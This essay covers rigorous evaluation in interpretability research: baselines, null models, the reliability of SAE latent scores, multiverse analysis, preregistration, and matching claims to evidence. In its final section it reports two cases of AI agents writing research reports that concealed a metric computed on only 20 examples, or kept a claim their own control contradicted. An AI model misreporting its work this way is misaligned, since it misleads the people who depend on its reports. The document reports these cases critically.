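One can find the right simple baseline by deleting the part of the method that represents the claim. For analogies, that part is the offset, so the baseline returns the nearest neighbour of the third word. For a claim that a language model processes sentences as the brain does, the baseline might keep only sentence length and position. The margin over this baseline is usually a better headline result than the method's score.

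A rival method is meant to perform well, so a paper should state which layers, labels and amount of tuning each side received, whichever side wins. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses an experiment on making a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Steering with a direction computed from average activations scored 84.5, while the same recipe applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. But the first method intervened at layer 20 and the second at layer 25, so the result shows that one complete procedure beat another without isolating the SAE as the cause.

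Null models have their own sampling error. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), for example, compares removing selected attention heads with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, one random set had a surprisingly large effect, and eight more sets showed that the effect depended mostly on the seed. The paper considers one seed adequate when a control has a small effect in the expected direction, but recommends at least five when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, but it introduces a small bias because a control that looks fine by luck is never rerun with other seeds.

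### Who and what the average covers

An evaluation's data requirements can exclude units even when researchers don't deliberately choose among them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that requiring exactly ten activating examples per latent removed 51% of the latents from its test of Apertus 8B, an open language model. An average score computed after this filter covers only the remaining 49%. The paper's reporting checklist therefore includes how many examples each description used, how the researchers picked them, and the name, size and domain of the text.

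*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) recommends evaluating on random or complete slices of the data and reporting the cases where a method fails. A simple version for a paper that prints latents would be to show twenty chosen latents beside twenty random ones in the same format.

A second dataset is most informative when a researcher looks at individual units. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the average "detection" score for Pythia 160M stayed between .655 and .688 on four collections of text, but individual latents were much less stable. The paper also used "simulation" scores, for which a language model predicts a latent's value at each token. The ten latents with the best simulation scores on the Pile and the ten best on C4, both broad collections of text, overlapped only .68 times as much as two random sets of ten would. A researcher who used these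 scores to decide which latents to study would have chosen different ones depending on the dataset.

A latent's scores can differ between datasets without any error. For example, a latent that responds to something found in computer code but never in encyclopedia articles should score differently on the two. That explanation is less plausible for datasets as similar as the Pile and C4. Testing on a similar second dataset therefore measures reliability, while testing on a very different one measures how far the description generalizes.

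### Variation between runs

To measure whether a latent's score is a stable property of that latent, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses the intraclass correlation coefficient:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variance in scores between latents divided by the sum of that variance and the variance within a latent, which is how much a latent's score varies when the evaluation is repeated. If the two variances are .03 and .01, the ICC is .75, which is good by convention. An ICC below .5 is poor, because more than half of the variation is noise.

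The researchers repeated the evaluation with new random draws of example passages, a choice that few readers would think to ask about. None of the four scores they tested reached .5 on either of their two models:

| Score | Pythia 160M | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −.02 | −.05 |
| Detection | .18 | .07 |
| Fuzzing | .35 | .16 |
| Purity | −.01 | −.08 |

Purity measures whether a latent's high values occur only with the concept in its description. Rewording the descriptions mattered far less for three of the four scores. Simulation, for instance, had an ICC of .86 on Pythia and .93 on Apertus when only the wording changed. Fuzzing was the exception, with ICCs of .24 and .27.

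Averaging over several draws helps if there is some signal to begin with. With m independent draws, the reliability of the average is

$$\frac{m \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}}$$

For detection on Pythia, five draws would bring reliability just above .5, and about 14 would bring it to .75. For simulation, where the ICC is near zero, the experiment provides no evidence that more draws would help. These figures apply to the scores of individual latents. The average over a few hundred latents can still be quite stable, so a paper that reports only averages needs fewer repetitions than one that picks out its best latents.

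The proposed Stability Check varies one choice, by default the random draw, and computes the ICC and the overlap between the lists of top latents. A score passes if its ICC is at least .5 and the overlap is at least twice that of random lists. Passing is a weak guarantee, because an ICC of .5 means that half of the variation is noise, and even a perfectly repeatable score can measure the wrong thing.

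A researcher comparing two SAEs also needs to know the smallest reliable difference, which Chanin computes from the spread across seeds. Differences between architectures are often small compared with everything else that varies. On Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the choice among three SAE architectures accounted for less than 7%. An SAE that leads by a few hundredths after one draw may not be better.

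*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates SAEs, probes, attention maps and concept bottleneck models (which predict through human-named concepts) on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. None meets all three, and SAEs fail on reproducibility while probes pass. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reproducibility rating for SAEs fits the evidence from retraining.

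### All settings tried

A paper should report how many evaluation settings were tried, because readers can't estimate the chance of a false positive without that number. If there is no real effect, a researcher who tries 20 independent settings has a 1 − .95²⁰ = 64% chance of getting at least one result with p < .05. In practice settings aren't independent, so the figure will differ.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated this problem in psychology. Their imaginary analyst could choose between two outcome measures, collect a few more participants, adjust for gender and drop an experimental condition. When no real effect existed, an analyst free to do all four still found a significant one about 61% of the time.

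Multiverse analysis makes such choices visible. The researcher lists the defensible options at each step, computes the result for every combination, and reports the whole distribution. Mahale's circuit search took this form, with 15,840 combinations. A smaller example is the comparison of the two analogy formulas with and without the exclusion rule, which gave four accuracies between .21 and .75.

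Barez and colleagues suggest summarizing sensitivity to settings as the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. Here that is (.75 − .21)/.54, or about 1, so the gap between the highest and lowest accuracies is about as large as the average accuracy. This ratio doesn't show which choice is responsible, so a paper should also report all four accuracies.

The results of a multiverse analysis depend on which settings the researcher includes. A researcher can hide an effect by adding poor settings, or protect one by leaving out the settings that break it. Counting the combinations that show the effect also gives every setting equal weight, even if one is clearly better. The researcher therefore has to justify the list, and it helps to say which setting they would have chosen if they could use only one.

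Such choices matter even when experts aren't trying to mislead anyone, as a well-known brain imaging study showed. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans and the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the scans the same way, and their conclusions differed substantially. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this study as part of the re-examination that pushed neuroscience towards stricter methods.

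The choice of metric also affects how SAEs rank. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, the metrics broadly agreed on the ranking, with an average rank correlation of .44. For variants of one design, which is what most papers compare, the average fell to .08. Probing with one latent and probing with ten tended to rank the variants in opposite orders (−.4). Anyone who tries several metrics on similar SAEs therefore has a good chance of finding one that favours the new design. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report every dimension of an evaluation, not only the favourable ones. They also want probing papers to show how accuracy changes across layers, because the best layer is itself chosen by searching.

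### Deciding in advance

Researchers can also address this problem by preregistering a study. Before seeing the results, they publish a dated plan that states the hypothesis, the data, the main measure and what would count as failure. They can still run other analyses, but the paper has to present them as additions to the plan. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees in advance to publish the study whatever the results, including negative ones.

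Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports. The first hypothesis received support in 96% of ordinary papers and 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for replications or for ideas they doubt, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, it is hard to believe that 96% of the hypotheses tested in ordinary papers are right.

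Preregistration is an imperfect fit for representation research because anyone can download GPT-2 and run the experiment before registering the plan. Psychologists who register before collecting their data can't analyse it early. Preregistration would be more credible here if researchers developed the analysis on one model and registered it for a model that comes out later, or for data that a third party withholds.

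An easier substitute is to hold out some of the data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of its text to train SAEs, 20% to decide what each latent meant, and the last 20% to test those meanings. A list of concepts fixed before the search, such as Templeton and colleagues' London boroughs, can have the same effect.

### Matching the claim to the measure

*Rigor in AI* (2025) uses "interpretative rigor" for the step from findings to claims, and asks whether the inferences are explicit and justified. In work on representations, the most common fault is measuring an association and describing it as something the model does.

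*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measured how much this matters for SAE latents. The researchers labeled each latent with the next token most overrepresented where the latent was active, and accepted a label if the token was more than four times as common there as in the text overall. All 16 null latents failed this test, so it seemed strict enough. Then they removed the most strongly labeled latents one at a time and checked whether the model got worse at predicting the labeled token in particular. It did for 45% of these latents, compared with 0.5% of control latents that were about as active.

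The label was therefore informative, but the evidence supported a claim such as "this latent helps the model predict the token" in only 45% of cases. The claim may still be true in the other 55%, because the model may compute the same thing elsewhere, so that removing the latent does little damage, or the effect may be too small to detect. The share of supported claims varied from 24% to 58% between the layers and models tested. A paper could report that the latents were active before these tokens and that removing them specifically harmed the prediction of those tokens in 45% of cases.

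Some measures can't support the claim at all. Suppose researchers propose a linear map that translates one network's activations into another's, and report CKA as evidence that the map is right. CKA can't show this, because it compares the two sets of activations without using the map. When the same paper rotated the map at random, R² fell to about −.96, worse than always predicting the average, but CKA did not change. A rule that accepted a map if either score exceeded .5 passed 12 of 20 null maps on Pythia models. A quick way to detect this problem is to replace the map with a random one and check whether the score changes.

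Lamsiyah and colleagues sort the evidence for different claims by strength. For a latent's description, a few selected examples are weak evidence, correct predictions on new text are moderate evidence, and tests with misleading near-misses are stronger. For a claim about mechanism, a targeted intervention with the predicted effect is only moderate evidence, because an edit can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

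Interventions also have defaults that papers should state. An SAE reconstructs an activation h only approximately, so h = b + Dz + e, where b is a constant and e is the error. If a researcher changes the latents from z to z′ and inserts the new reconstruction, the model loses e as well, and any damage combines the edit with that loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that keeps the error:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

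Two papers that remove the same latent could report different effects simply because only one of them used this version.

### Rewriting "king minus man plus woman equals queen"

Taken literally, the famous equation claims that two vectors are identical. A results statement that follows the standard could use figures already in the literature:

> In the Google News embeddings, the word closest to king − man + woman is king. The closest word is queen if the search excludes the three words in the question. We chose this question because it is easy to follow. Across all 19,544 questions in the Google analogy set, accuracy is 74% with the exclusion and 21% without it. In three other embedding spaces, the method scored 53% to 60% with the exclusion, and returning the nearest neighbour of the third word scored 11% to 25%. On a second test set, we checked how often the offsets of correct pairs were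 more parallel than those of shuffled pairs, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. They were more parallel 85% of the time for inflections and 56% of the time for the group of relations that includes male and female. The embeddings encode some relations partly as shared directions.

The last sentence is much weaker than the equation, but the numbers support it. The 56% is an average over ten relations, so a paper about gender would need the figure for male and female words alone. It would also need the spread across retrained embeddings and the results for the multiplicative formula.

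A short version for an abstract could be "apart from the three input words, the word closest to king − man + woman is queen". The few extra words let readers know which answers the search allowed.

### Objections

The most practical complaint is about compute, and Barez and colleagues concede that their full evaluation could require too much of it for large studies. However, the items differ enormously in how much they need. Restoring the excluded words requires one more search. *The Dead Salmons* points out that shuffled labels, random rotations and layers with fresh random weights need no retraining, and that resampling can reuse saved activations. Frozen SAEs need more compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, so three baselines with three seeds each would take about 108 hours. That is reasonable for a paper that proposes a new SAE design, but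 perhaps not for one that uses a published SAE to study a single behaviour.

Most researchers can't retrain the language model itself, and companies rarely release versions of a model that differ only in the seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate, and that the Pythia and OLMo 2 models allow some tests of this kind. It also notes that not every study has to examine every kind of variation. A paper can leave out other seeds if it limits its claim to one released model.

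A stricter standard could also discourage exploration, which is a more serious worry. Many useful ideas in this field began with somebody looking at odd examples, and a researcher who must defend every choice in advance may not look. Lan and colleagues think a free-form start was good for the field, and *The Dead Salmons* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. Both positions seem right, provided researchers label such work as exploratory in the abstract as well as in the limitations. They can still report how many units they looked at, which takes little effort.

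Null models can give false reassurance if they are too easy to beat. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, even the most realistic null latent, a noisy copy of a real one, kept relatively little of the original's association with its token, so it was easy to reject. Neeraj and Sarkar's 58 apparently certified latents had also beaten a null that was too weak. A paper should state what its null preserves and what it destroys, so that readers can look for alternative explanations the null did not rule out.

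The opposite mistake is a test so strict that real effects fail it. *Null Controls* guards against this with positive controls, which are cases where the researchers know the property is present. In its clearest example, from physics, a simplified model of a system should be able to predict its own future. A model that maps every state to zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. When the researchers added a second test, of whether the simplified model preserves measurable quantities, the two tests together rejected all 72 null models in a controlled experiment and accepted all 24 correct ones. But when the researchers estimated the simplified models from data instead of constructing them from the known answer, the tests accepted only 17 of the 24 positive controls, a shortfall that null models alone would not have revealed.

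Finally, authors can follow a standard in form only. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to set minimum requirements without certifying that a result is correct. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) has two examples from research reports written by AI agents. One report named its evaluation metric, as a checklist would require, but didn't disclose that the metric was computed on only the first 20 examples. An automated evaluator found the discrepancy by following the stated instructions on the full dataset. In the other project, the researchers' own control showed that removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. This contradicted the claim that the circuit was important, but the claim stayed in the report. Human judges noted only that the choice of circuit size lacked justification.

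A reviewer who only checks that a random baseline is present would pass the second report. Checklists help reviewers find missing numbers more than they ensure that anyone reads the reported ones, so authors should also publish code that reproduces the main table, and reviewers should compare the control with the conclusion. Lan and colleagues cite reporting standards in other fields as precedents, including one for gene-expression experiments and one for grading medical evidence. These show that a field can agree on a standard, but finding out whether the standard improved the research requires comparing papers from before and after its adoption.
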